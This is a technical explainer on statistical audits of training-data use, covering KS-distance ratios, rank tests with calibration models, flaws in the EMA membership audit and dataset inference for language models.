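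Huang and colleagues suggest that the KS distance may work badly when there are few classes, as with the two-class X-rays, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since MNIST has ten. Their plots suggest another cause. On an X-ray fold that the target had trained on, its confidences overlap heavily with the query model's, yet its KS distance is larger than the calibration model's. This can happen because the KS distance depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the query model gives every scan a confidence above 0.999, and the target gives every scan between 0.99 and 0.999. The two models give almost the same confidences, but their KS distance is 1, the largest possible. A poor calibration model that matches the query model on 60% of the scans and fails on the rest has a distance of only 0.4. The ratio of the two distances is 2.5, so the verdict is "not used".

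The KS distance also ignores direction, so a target that is more confident than the query model counts as far from it. This may have happened in the re-test. The target had five times as many training images as each query model, so if every model made the same number of passes over its data, the target took five times as many training steps. That could easily have made it more confident than the query model, even on the query model's own training images.

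A worse calibration set raised the ratio for the MNIST folds. The target and the query models had not changed, so the calibration model must have moved closer to the query models. Its distance from them therefore does not reliably measure how much a model can learn from related data.

### Why a cut-off of 1 controls no error rate

The cut-off of 1 would be a problem even with a better distance. Liu and Tsaftaris give no false positive rate for it, but one follows from a symmetry argument.

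In the most favorable case for the auditor, the calibration set is as large as the consortium's training data and comes from the same process, and the auditor knows the training recipe exactly. If the consortium never used the hospital's scans, the target and the calibration model come from the same procedure and differ only by chance. Their distances from the query model, T for the target and C for the calibration model, are therefore exchangeable, and each is equally likely to be the smaller. Leaving aside exact ties, the ratio T/C falls below 1 half the time, so the audit has a 50% chance of accusing an honest consortium.

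Adding query scans doesn't change this, because the symmetry holds for any number of them. The unseen X-rays in the 2021 re-test come closest to the favorable case, with 4,000 training images on each side. Their ratio was 0.99 with the undamaged calibration set, and 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.09 with degraded ones.

In less favorable cases, the false positive rate depends on which model is better. If the calibration model has too little data and ends up far from the query model, the rate can approach 100%. If it has much more data than the target, the rate can approach zero, but the audit will miss real use. The auditor usually doesn't know how much data the developer had, and so cannot tell whether the audit is more likely to produce a false positive or miss real use.

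Liu and Tsaftaris advise repeating the experiment when the ratio is close to 1. Averaging the distances of many calibration models makes the denominator steadier, but there is still only one target. Even if that target was not trained on the dataset, its distance will fall below the calibration average about half the time.

Smirnov's formula cannot provide the missing error rate either. Its p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of items, but randomness in training also makes models differ. In the MNIST experiment, the target trained on the query dataset was 0.049 from the query model. With 60,000 images on each side, Smirnov's threshold at α = 0.05 is about 0.008, so a KS test would find a significant difference between these two models even though they were trained on the same images.

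The TOFU benchmark, in which Maini and colleagues test language models on questions about fictional authors, has the same weakness. They run a KS test between a model that has supposedly unlearned some of the authors and a model trained without them, and use the p-value to score the unlearning. With only one retrained model, they cannot measure how much two models trained without those authors would differ from each other.

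### Ranking the target among many calibration models

The remedy is to train several calibration models and see whether the target is unusual among them. The auditor trains K calibration models, measures the distance of each from the query model, and counts how many are at least as close as the target. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration models at least as close as the target) / (K + 1).

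If the developer did not use the query dataset, and the target and the calibration models are exchangeable, the target is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 calibration models, it has a 1/20 chance of being the closest of the 20 models. If the auditor reports "used" whenever p is at most 0.05, the report will be wrong in 5% of cases where the developer did not use the dataset. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 calibration models, and 0.01 requires at least 99. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the general result behind this test, which holds for any distribution of scores, even when some are tied.

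In the earlier example, the distance from the query model was 0.39 for the target and 0.50 for the single calibration model. Suppose the auditor trains 18 more calibration models, and two of the 19 are within 0.39 of the query model. The p-value is (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15, so the ratio of 0.78 was not significant evidence of use.

The test's power depends on how far training on the query dataset moves the target, compared with the spread among models not trained on it. If the distances follow a bell curve and training on the dataset moves the target two standard deviations closer, a test with 19 calibration models detects this 56% of the time. For a shift of three standard deviations, the detection rate is 85%. An unlimited number of calibration models would raise these figures only to 64% and 91%.

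The ranking works with any single number per model, so the auditor can replace the KS distance with the average confidence on the query dataset. The count in the formula then becomes the number of calibration models at least as confident as the target. The auditor no longer needs the query model. A target that is more confident than expected also no longer counts as evidence that it was not trained on the query dataset.

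#### One model is one observation

The auditor should not treat each scan as independent evidence of whether the target is unusual. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, show how misleading this can be. They audit models that recognize the same person or vehicle across different cameras, after deleting all images of some individuals. For each deleted image, they rank the target's loss among the losses of comparison models trained by the same procedure without that image. They scale the ranks from 0 to 1 and average them, so a target that was also trained without the deleted images should score about 0.5.

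The method easily detected heavy use. When Chen and colleagues switched on a part of the network that had trained on the deleted individuals, the average on one benchmark fell from 0.500 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with four comparison models. But the averages of honest models also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.085, which is 5.8 times the value expected if each person were independent evidence. Chen and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in training, and point out that one model's losses are correlated across images. A model that happens to train well will have a low loss on almost everyone. The researchers therefore judge each result against the measured variation among honest models, so the average has to move by about 0.17 before it counts as evidence.

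Individual ranks can still help locate partial use. In a separate experiment with 676 deleted people, Chen and colleagues let the model train on 14 of them, or about 2%. The overall average detected a violation only when the share reached 5%. But when they sorted the people by average rank, all 14 were among the 15 most suspicious.

#### What has to match

The p-value is valid only if a target that was not trained on the dataset would be exchangeable with the calibration models, and many auditors cannot arrange this. The consortium's training data are one random draw of scans. Ideally, each calibration model would train on its own draw of the same size, so 19 models would need 19 times as much data as the consortium had.

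The 19 models will be too similar to one another if they are all trained on one calibration set and differ only in the random seed, which controls the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the choice of scans affects the distance from the query model as much as the choice of seed does, a target that was not trained on the query dataset will be the closest of the 20 models about 15% of the time, not 5%. Training on different random subsets of one large pool is better, but the subsets overlap, so the models still vary less than they should.

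How the consortium removed the scans also matters, because the calibration models stand for targets trained from scratch without the query dataset. Developers often prefer to edit the existing model, which takes less computation. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and applied several editing methods to each. One method dampens the parameters that matter most for the data to be forgotten. After this editing, the models' accuracy on those data had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points across seeds, although the editing itself involved no randomness. Models retrained from scratch usually varied less than edited ones. The calibration models may therefore vary too little to represent a model that the consortium edited in good faith.

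### What the models cost

Training 19 small classifiers takes little compute. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) lists the compute needed to train sets of imitation models on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip.

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* reports that training 64 copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on 25,000 small images each took 5.8 GPU-hours in total. At that rate, training 19 calibration models would take 1.7 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning a small language model is also manageable. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the TOFU questions in about ten minutes, so an auditor who only wants to know what data went into the fine-tuning could train 19 such models in just over three hours.

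Training language models from scratch takes far more computation. The same estimates put 127 models with one billion parameters at 932 GPU-hours, or 139 hours for 19 of them. These figures assume only about half a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per model. Hayes and colleagues follow a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to about 20 billion tokens per model. Nineteen calibration models would then take around 5,300 GPU-hours. Computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so under this rule a model 100 times larger needs 10,000 times as much. An outside auditor cannot repeat the training of a commercial language model even once.

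Ranking datasets instead of models takes less compute, because the auditor trains no imitation models. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* does this for an outside auditor who has many datasets the target was not trained on. It reduces each dataset to a fingerprint of 678 measurements of the target's behavior, and scores how abnormal the query dataset's fingerprint is compared with those of these unseen datasets. The p-value is (1 + the number of unseen datasets at least as abnormal as the query dataset)/(n + 1), where n is the number of unseen datasets.

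In the hospital's case, this would require unseen scans from at least 19 other hospitals, with each hospital counting as one observation. It would solve the problem of having only one hospital on each side, as long as the departed hospital is not unusual among the 20. If it is the only one with a new scanner, the target's outputs on its scans may be abnormal even if the target never trained on them.

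### Knowing the training recipe

Imitating the target also requires knowing how it was trained, including settings such as the learning rate and batch size. In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of not knowing these settings. They fine-tuned image classifiers and tried to identify individual training images by comparing the target with imitation models, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unseen images. When they chose the imitation models' settings to maximize accuracy, they identified only 25% as many training images as when they knew the true settings.

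Pradhan and colleagues recovered nearly all of what had been lost by choosing the settings that made the imitation models' losses most similar to the target's. An auditor who does this should compare the models on calibration data only, because matching them on the query dataset would also match any trace of training on it. The search needed at least 16 candidate settings, each the result of 20 tuning trials. By their formula, an auditor who wants 19 calibration models would have to train 338 models in total.

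Findings differ on how much detection suffers when the auditor's models have a different architecture from the target. Pradhan and colleagues found that a mismatch cut the detection rate by about 93%. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports only a minimal effect from using a different type of image classifier from the target. The difference may be partly due to the set-up. Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks on only 50 or 100 images per class, so the choice of pretrained network may have shaped much of the output.

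Both results concern single items, where a poor imitation of the target mainly makes members harder to find. In the rank test, a poor imitation can also cause false accusations. If the consortium used a better training recipe than the auditor, its model may be more confident on the hospital's scans than all 19 calibration models, even if it never trained on those scans. The p-value is then 0.05, the same as if the model had trained on them.

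The auditor can reduce this risk by reserving some calibration scans that none of the models trained on. Each model's score is its average confidence on the hospital's scans minus its average confidence on the reserved scans. Suppose the target averages 0.93 on the hospital's scans and 0.88 on the reserved ones, while a calibration model trained on too little data averages 0.85 and 0.80. The target looks suspicious on the hospital's scans alone, but both models score 0.05, so there is no evidence of use. This correction works only if a better recipe raises confidence equally on both sets of scans. A recipe that raises it more on the hospital's scans, for example because they are sharper, would still make an honest consortium look guilty.

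## Judging each item first and then the whole dataset

The rank test needs at least 19 calibration models. Ensembled Membership Auditing (EMA), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs only one, and the auditor uses it differently. The calibration model no longer stands in for a target that never had the query dataset. It shows how a model's outputs on its own training items differ from its outputs on new ones. The auditor turns that difference into a rule for single items, applies the rule to the target, and pools the results:

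1. Split the calibration set in two, and train a calibration model on one part with the target's training recipe.
2. Run both parts through the calibration model and compute three scores for each item: correctness (1 if the model's top label is right, 0 if it is wrong), confidence in the true label, and negative entropy, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one label.
3. For each score, choose the threshold that best separates the items the model trained on from the items it did not.
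4. Run the query dataset through the target. Write down 1 ("member") for every item that reaches at least one of the three thresholds, and 0 ("non-member") for every item that misses all three.
5. Use a t-test to compare this list of ones and zeros with an equally long list that contains only ones.

If the p-value is 0.1 or less, the auditor concludes that the developer removed the dataset or never used it. If it is higher, the auditor concludes that the dataset was used. Huang and colleagues describe this p-value as the probability that the target model memorized the dataset, but p-values don't measure that probability.

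### Every correct answer counts as a member

The three scores and the method for setting their thresholds come from *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020), where the goal was to identify single training items. The best threshold is the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of training items at or above the threshold and the share of unseen items below it.

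Suppose the auditor trains the calibration model on 500 scans and holds out another 500. With a confidence threshold of 0.90, 80% of the training scans and 60% of the held-out scans reach it, so the balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 0.60. With a threshold of 0.97, the shares are 65% and 35%, and the balanced accuracy is 0.65. If no other threshold gives a higher balanced accuracy, the auditor uses 0.97.

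Correctness is either 0 or 1, so the auditor chooses between those two values as the threshold. If the calibration model correctly classifies all its training scans and 94% of the others, a threshold of 1 gives a balanced accuracy of (1.00 + 0.06)/2 = 0.53, barely better than guessing. A threshold of 0 gives 0.50, because every scan reaches it. The auditor therefore picks 1. Since passing one threshold is enough, every scan that the target model classifies correctly counts as a member, even if its confidence in the right diagnosis is 0.55, far below the confidence threshold of 0.97.

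Some misclassified scans count as members too. *SHAPr* (2021) points out that entropy is low for any confident prediction, right or wrong. If the target puts 99% on the wrong diagnosis, the scan gets the same negative entropy as if the target had put 99% on the right one, and that score alone can be enough to count the scan as a member. Song and Mittal proposed a modified entropy that uses the true label, but EMA uses the plain version.

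In practice, an item counts as a non-member only if the target gets it wrong and is unsure about it. EMA is therefore close to a test of accuracy, and the target may be very accurate on scans it never saw. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, call accuracy a misleading measure of removal. In their view, the target should make the same predictions as a model retrained without the data, including the same mistakes.

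### Results on digits and X-rays

Huang and colleagues tested EMA on the same digits and chest X-rays on which the ratio of KS distances had failed. The digit classifier made 50 passes over its training data, and the X-ray classifier made 30. (The paper gives a calibration set of 1,000 digits, but the commands in the code that Huang and colleagues published set it to 10,000.)

EMA made no mistakes in this experiment. Each task had seven query datasets and six calibration sets, which ranged from undamaged to half degraded, giving 84 verdicts in all. The p-value was 1.00 for every fold the target had trained on and 0.00 for every other query dataset.

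Poor calibration data did little harm because they affect only the thresholds. When correctness is one of the scores, most items pass regardless of the other two thresholds.

### Why three items decide the verdict

EMA's null hypothesis is that the developer used the dataset, so the auditor never has to demonstrate use, and with little data the verdict will usually be "used".

The size of the test statistic follows from a short calculation. Suppose that z of the N query items count as non-members. The mean of the list is then 1 − z/N, which differs from the mean of the list of ones by z/N. The sample variance of the list is z(N − z)/(N(N − 1)), and the list of ones has no variance at all. The standard error of the difference is √(z(N − z)/(N²(N − 1))), and dividing z/N by it gives

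t = √(z(N − 1)/(N − z)).

For large N this is close to √z, so the size of the dataset hardly matters. Three non-members among 2,000 scans give a t of 1.73, and three among 20 scans give 1.83. Comparing t with Student's distribution with 2N − 2 degrees of freedom gives these p-values:

| Items judged non-members | N = 5 | N = 100 | N = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
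| 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When N is 5 or more, the verdict stays "used" with two non-members and changes to "not used" with three. The p-values Huang and colleagues report fit this formula. Values such as 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08 recur in their results for larger sets, and 0.35 and 0.14 recur for sets of five.

A stricter significance level doesn't help much. In large datasets, it takes four non-members to reach p = 0.05 and seven to reach 0.01, but these are still fixed numbers of items rather than shares of the dataset. The problem is the list of ones, which represents a target that never fails on a training item. If real targets fail on even a small fraction of their training items, a large enough query dataset will contain three such failures.

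The same formula shows that the margin in the main experiment was narrow. A p-value of 1.00 means that none of the 2,000 digits in a used fold counted as a non-member, but three non-members would have been enough to reverse the verdict.

#### How many unseen items failed

Huang and colleagues also tried a KS test in place of the t-test. On the unseen digits it gave p-values between 0.08 and 0.27. Three of the six were above 0.1, and each of those is a false "used" result. They suggest that the KS test does not suit lists of ones and zeros because it was made for continuous values.

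The number of single items that EMA judged to be non-members can be calculated from those p-values, because the KS distance between the two lists is z/N and Smirnov's formula can be solved for z. Between about 63 and 80 of the 2,000 unseen digits must have counted as non-members, so EMA mistook about 96% of them for training data. For the unseen X-rays, with an undamaged calibration set, the same calculation gives about 61 non-members out of 800, or 8%.

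Huang and colleagues rejected a majority vote because the best membership inference methods were right only about 70% of the time on single items. Under EMA's rule a majority vote would have failed, since nearly every item passes. The t-test worked because 63 failures are far more than three, even though they made up only 3% of the digits.

### Too little data and too much

The three-item rule can fail in both directions. To see how often, suppose that every misclassified scan misses all three thresholds. (Some will pass on entropy, so the true number of non-members is somewhat lower.)

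An honest consortium's model might misclassify 2% of the departed hospital's scans, which it never trained on. With 20 scans, the chance of two errors or fewer is 99%, so the audit almost always marks the scans as used. A consortium that did train on the hospital's scans might have a model that still gets 0.3% of them wrong, perhaps because some labels are mistaken. With 2,000 scans, it will make six errors on average. The chance of at least three is 94%, and the audit then marks the scans as unused.

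| Scans in the query dataset | Chance of a verdict of "used" if the consortium used them (0.3% errors) | Chance of a verdict of "used" if it did not (2% errors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 68% |
| 500 | 81% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 6% | under 0.1% |

With 500 scans, the audit would usually be right in both cases. But the best number of scans depends on the two error rates, which the auditor doesn't know. If the target made errors on only 0.5% of unseen scans, even an audit with 500 scans would produce a false accusation more than half the time.

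The appendix of the EMA paper shows what happens with small query datasets. Huang and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with fewer query images, again with six calibration sets. The results for the unseen digits were:

| Unseen digits in the query dataset | p-value with undamaged calibration data | Non-members this implies | False verdicts of "used", out of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 or 500 | 0.00 | 8 or more | 0 |
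| 200 | 0.01 | 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1 | 6 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the errors at 200 digits and below to imperfect calibration data. That explanation fits the single error at 200 digits, but at 50 and below the verdict was wrong even with undamaged calibration data, because there were too few digits to contain three failures. The verdict was right for house numbers even in sets of five, because a model trained on handwritten digits fails on most of them.

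With X-rays, 50 unseen images were enough for correct verdicts, but with five images every verdict was "used". The X-ray model's more frequent mistakes are a likelier explanation for the result at 50 than the one Huang and colleagues give, that EMA is robust with very small query datasets. The X-ray model's scores separated used from unseen images less clearly than the digit model's did, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its having only two classes. Yet the audit needed fewer images, because about 8% of the unseen X-rays counted as non-members, compared with only about 4% of the unseen digits. EMA thus works best on models that generalize badly, and a developer who did not use the data is at most risk of a false accusation when the model is very accurate.

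### A re-implementation for hospitals

In *A unified method to revoke the private data of patients*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) rebuilt EMA as part of software for removing patients' data from a trained model. Their MNIST results show both failures, although the paper presents the audit as robust.

They trained a small network on 10,000 digits and audited samples of those same digits. The p-value, averaged over five runs, was 1.00 with 100 digits, 0.34 with 500, 0.42 with 1,000 and 0.086 with 2,000. EMA's cut-off is 0.1, so by that average it would wrongly classify the sample of 2,000 as unused. A network about four times as large, which could presumably fit its training data better, had an average p-value of 1.00 at every sample size. For samples of ten unseen digits, the average was about 0.7 with both networks, well above the cut-off, so EMA would wrongly classify them as used.

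Zhou and colleagues also trained the larger network on three quarters of the training data, leaving out a set of 100 digits. An audit of those digits gave a p-value of 0.157, which is the formula's value for two non-members out of 100. They describe this as weakly denying membership, but at a cut-off of 0.1 the verdict is "used". They also tested removing the digits with SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data so that the developer can delete items by retraining only the model whose part contained them. The audit then gave 0.318, the value for a single non-member, so the verdict would still have been "used" even though the removal was complete.

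The software then makes the audit part of the training objective. It trains a new, smaller model to keep the old one's skills but score badly on the data to be forgotten. For the same 100 digits, one such model had a p-value of 0.00108, compared with 0.0436 for a model of the same size trained from scratch without them. By the formula, these values correspond to ten and four digits judged non-members. The extra non-members are a side effect of the removal, not evidence that it was more thorough, because a model that had never seen the digits would have only about four. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless count the lower p-value as better forgetting. A developer can easily pass EMA by making the model slightly worse on the disputed items.

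### The 2023 follow-up

*Is EMA Robust?* (Alag, Huang and Li, 2023), co-written by two of EMA's inventors, found a pattern of false negatives on large datasets when the developer uses dropout, pruning or MemGuard. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorizes less. Pruning deletes connections to make the model smaller, and MemGuard adds noise to the output probabilities to make membership inference harder.

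Under the 2021 paper's reversed labels, a false negative is unseen data that the audit labels "used". The tables above show that this error becomes rarer as datasets grow, so the new pattern fits the ordinary meaning much better, in which the developer used the data and the audit missed it. The three-item rule predicts such misses, because dropout and pruning can both raise the number of training items that a model gets wrong, and in a large dataset a tiny increase is enough for the audit to miss the data.

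MemGuard should have less effect, because it changes the probabilities but not the top label, so a correctly classified item still passes on correctness. But its noise can lower the negative entropy of confident mistakes so that they no longer pass as members. In a large dataset, three such mistakes are again enough.

Across three datasets, Alag and colleagues found that larger convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, were harder to audit. Changing the set of scores that EMA combines improved its performance by up to 5%. They also propose EMA-Zero, which needs no outside calibration data because it creates the calibration set with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce artificial examples resembling real ones. They report results comparable to EMA's with as few as 100 samples for training the generator. This could help an auditor who has almost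 no unseen scans, but the generated data replace only the data used to set the thresholds. If the final step is still the t-test against a list of ones, three non-members are still enough to determine the result.

### Repairing the test

The auditor can keep the judgements on single items and replace the list of ones with judgements on data that the target certainly never saw. The null hypothesis becomes that the developer did not use the query dataset. If so, query items and unseen items should pass at the same rate. The auditor therefore returns a verdict of "used" only if the pass rate is significantly higher on the query dataset. The auditor can compute the p-value by shuffling the labels "query" and "unseen", or with Fisher's exact test, which gives the same answer without simulation when the items are independent.

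Both of the problems above disappear. If 98% of unseen scans pass, a set of 20 unseen scans would all pass 67% of the time. All 20 of the hospital's scans passing is therefore no evidence of use. If 6 of 2,000 hospital scans fail and 40 of 2,000 unseen scans do, the p-value is below one in a million and the verdict is "used", despite the six failures.

Audits of removal methods often make this kind of comparison. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes the common procedure, which is to mix the removed items with an equal number of unseen ones and measure how well a membership score separates the two groups. Researchers take an AUC close to 0.5 as a sign that removal succeeded, though a weak test would give the same result.

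The rule for counting members needs to change as well. As long as every correct answer counts as a member, the repaired test can only compare error rates. To detect the difference between error rates of 0.3% and 2% four times out of five, at a one-sided significance level of 0.05, the auditor needs roughly 500 scans on each side. The auditor could need far fewer by dropping correctness and entropy and using only the confidence threshold of 0.97. If the target behaves like the calibration model in the earlier example, 65% of training scans and 35% of unseen scans will pass that threshold, and about 33 scans on each side are enough.

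Balanced accuracy may not be the right measure for choosing that cut-off. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) repeats an earlier objection to average measures like this one, which is that a method can score well on them and still find few members when false alarms must be rare. Wang and colleagues add that researchers have tuned membership inference to identify members reliably, while checking that data has been removed depends on recognizing non-members. Two methods with the same AUC can differ widely in how well they recognize non-members.

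Any pass-or-fail rule also ignores how far each score is from the threshold. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* found that membership inference can be almost perfect for individual patients even when it is close to guessing across the whole dataset. A count of passing items gives such a patient's scan no more weight than one that barely passes. A t-test on the scores keeps this information and needs neither a threshold nor a calibration model.

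An auditor who uses thresholds should not compare the hospital's scans with the same held-back scans used to set them. The auditor picks a threshold that many of those held-back scans fail to reach on the calibration model, so they are somewhat more likely to fail on the target too. This would make the hospital's scans look more suspicious than they are. It is safer to reserve a third part of the calibration set for the comparison.

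The repair also means that EMA can no longer tolerate poor calibration data. Noisy or rotated images can still be used to set thresholds, but they can't serve as the baseline. If a tenth of the degraded calibration scans fail and only 2% of the hospital's clean scans do, the comparison will suggest that the consortium trained on the hospital's scans even though it didn't.

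## Auditing language models by pooling weak signals

Unlike the classifiers in the EMA experiments, which made dozens of passes over their images, language models usually make about one pass over trillions of tokens, so a single passage has very little influence on the finished model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if it used all its capacity to memorize training text, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token, or about two bits for a 1,000-token passage.

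Morris and colleagues also measured how well a simple loss threshold identifies training passages. They used F1, an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 0.5 here. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about seven training tokens per parameter, they predicted a score of 0.55 and measured 0.546. They predict a score of 0.5 for models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, which they say includes all current language models.

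Near-duplicates make this harder, because an unseen passage may differ by only a few words from one in the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues gave both explanations when they found that several membership scores barely beat chance on Pythia models.

Outside auditors also lack the resources for calibration models of this size, so their remaining option is to run the target model on many passages, for example from a writer's published books and unpublished drafts, and pool the weak scores.

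### Dataset inference for classifiers

Maini and colleagues (2021) detect stolen image classifiers by measuring how far images lie from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Training tends to push this boundary away from the training images. Their Blind Walk method estimates the distance using only labels, by changing an image step by step in a random direction until the label changes. It does this 30 times per image. The owner trains a small network on their own model's outputs to combine the 30 distances into one score, then uses a one-sided t-test to compare the scores of their images with those of public images. With only ten images per set, the method flagged most stolen models at the 5% level. An independent model got a p-value of 0.675 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

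*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) objects that this independent model had trained on the same public images that served as the baseline. This overlap would make the owner's images look less like training data by comparison and hide a false positive. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images between an owner and an honest rival. With ten images, the test falsely flagged the rival's model with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, and the p-value fell further with more images.

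Szyller and colleagues attribute the false positive to models trained on similar data having similar margins. But that alone should not produce a false positive, because the test compares two sets of images on one model, and the rival had trained on neither set. Something in the images or in the scoring network must have set the owner's images apart. Using a larger network or training it on more data did not remove the problem. Szyller and colleagues also found that a thief could escape detection by training on deliberately perturbed images, though this lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

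### Membership scores for text

For language models, Maini and colleagues replaced distances with scores computed from the probability of each token, so the auditor needs grey-box access. LLM Dataset Inference, their 2024 method, uses 52 scores, many of them variants of the following:

| Score | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | The average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token; perplexity is e raised to this power |
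| Min-K% | The loss averaged over only the K% of tokens the model found least likely |
| zlib ratio | Perplexity divided by the passage's size after compression with zlib, a standard compression program |
| Perturbation | Perplexity divided by the perplexity of an altered copy, for example one with typos, synonyms or deleted words |
| Reference model | The target's loss compared with that of another model that has not seen the passage |

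All of these tend to be lower for members. Suppose a model gives the five tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The loss is 1.45 and the perplexity is 4.3. Min-40% averages the loss over only the two least likely tokens, which gives 3.11.

Loss alone is misleading because some text is easy to predict. A standard copyright notice has a low loss even in a model that never saw that particular copy. The other scores are meant to correct for this. Min-K% leaves out the easy tokens, while the zlib ratio adjusts for repetitive text, which compresses well. The loss on an altered copy or under a reference model shows how predictable the passage is without memorization.

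No single score worked on every kind of text. A score based on replacing words with synonyms had a high AUC on philosophy papers but an AUC below 0.5 on abstracts of medical papers. Maini and colleagues therefore fit a new combination of scores for each audit.

### The procedure

In their terms, the query dataset is the "suspect set" and the calibration set is the "validation set". The auditor proceeds as follows:

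1. Split the passages in each set at random into two parts, A and B.
2. Run the A passages through the target and compute all the scores. Put the scores on a common scale, and replace the highest and lowest 2.5% of each score's values with its mean.
3. Fit a linear regression to the A passages, with 0 as the label for query passages and 1 for calibration passages.
4. Compute the same scores for the B passages, and use the weights from step 3 to combine them into one number per passage. Discard the highest and lowest 2.5%.
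5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the query passages in B have a lower average than the calibration passages in B.
6. Repeat this with ten random splits and combine the p-values by the formula p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). Return a verdict of "used" if p is below 0.1.

The regression treats the query passages as members before anyone knows whether they are. If the developer trained on them, the regression learns which scores reveal membership in this kind of text. If not, and the two sets are otherwise alike, it learns only chance differences between them.

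### Why the auditor tests on different passages

Those chance differences would produce a false accusation if the auditor tested the same passages used to fit the weights, because a regression with enough scores can always find a combination that separates two sets a little. For 1,000 passages in each set and 52 unrelated scores that carry no information, ordinary least squares gives a t of about 7.3 on the passages it was fitted to. The p-value would be around 10⁻¹³ even if the developer had used none of the passages. In general, t is roughly the square root of the number of such scores, so even 20 would give about 4.5.

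Part B avoids this because the auditor fixes the weights before looking at B. Weights that fit only chance patterns in A don't tend to separate the sets in B.

The split does not correct for real differences between the sets. If the published books contain more dialogue than the drafts, the regression can fit that difference in A and detect it again in B. A fitted combination is more vulnerable to distribution shift than a score chosen in advance, because the regression can use any difference that separates the two sets.

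It also weakens the protection that a one-sided test normally gives. If the published books are harder to predict than the drafts, the regression can treat high loss as a sign of membership. The books then average lower on the combined score in B, and the verdict is "used". Maini and colleagues found a similar reversal in two parts of the data they examined, where Min-K% had an AUC near 0.4, which means that training passages tended to look less familiar than unseen ones. An auditor should at least check whether the query passages in B also have lower loss and lower zlib ratios.

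All passages from one book should go into the same part. Otherwise the regression can learn the peculiarities of particular books in A and use them to classify passages from the same books in B. Three published books and three drafts are too few to split this way.

### Results on the Pile

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data came from the Pile, a public text collection with separate training and validation data. They audited 20 subsets of the Pile, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, comparing 1,000 training passages with 1,000 validation passages from each.

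For the 12-billion-parameter model, the p-value was below 0.1 on all 20 subsets, and often below 10⁻³⁰. The method worked better on larger models and on models whose training data contained duplicates. The researchers checked for false positives by comparing two 500-passage halves of each validation set, and found none. They report the p-values for these comparisons as above 0.5 in one place and above 0.1 in another.

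The false positive check was easier than a real audit because it compared random halves of one set, which are identically distributed, while books and drafts are not. It also used half as many passages as the main experiment, so it was less able to detect any difference. Zarzecki and colleagues later got 28 of 32 verdicts right on four Pile subsets, but failed to detect the Common Crawl training data at every model size. They also found false positives on other data where the two sets were not alike.

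The very small p-values are also hard to reconcile with the weakness of individual scores. With 1,000 passages per set in part B, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ implies that the combined score had an AUC of roughly 0.63 on single passages. Puerto and colleagues fitted a combination of ten scores on the Pile and reached an AUC of only 0.56 on paragraphs from scientific papers, one of their best subsets. The additional scores may explain part of the gap, but so may small differences between the training and validation passages.

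### What the threshold of 0.1 means

A threshold of 0.1 seems lenient for an accusation of copyright infringement. A single valid test would wrongly flag one in ten honest developers as having used the dataset. In 20 such tests on unused data, the chance of no false positives would be only 12%.

The rule for combining p-values from the ten splits makes the method much stricter. Ten p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.65, and the combined value falls below 0.1 only if the ten average about 0.01 or less. Twice the average of several valid p-values is also a valid p-value, however closely the tests are related, so the false positive rate at the 0.1 threshold is at most about 2%. The rule also explains how all the p-values for unseen data could be above 0.5, when about half of ordinary p-values would be below it.

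An auditor who runs only one split should therefore not keep the threshold of 0.1. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* describes a single t-test with a threshold of 0.01. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that a p-value above the threshold is inconclusive.

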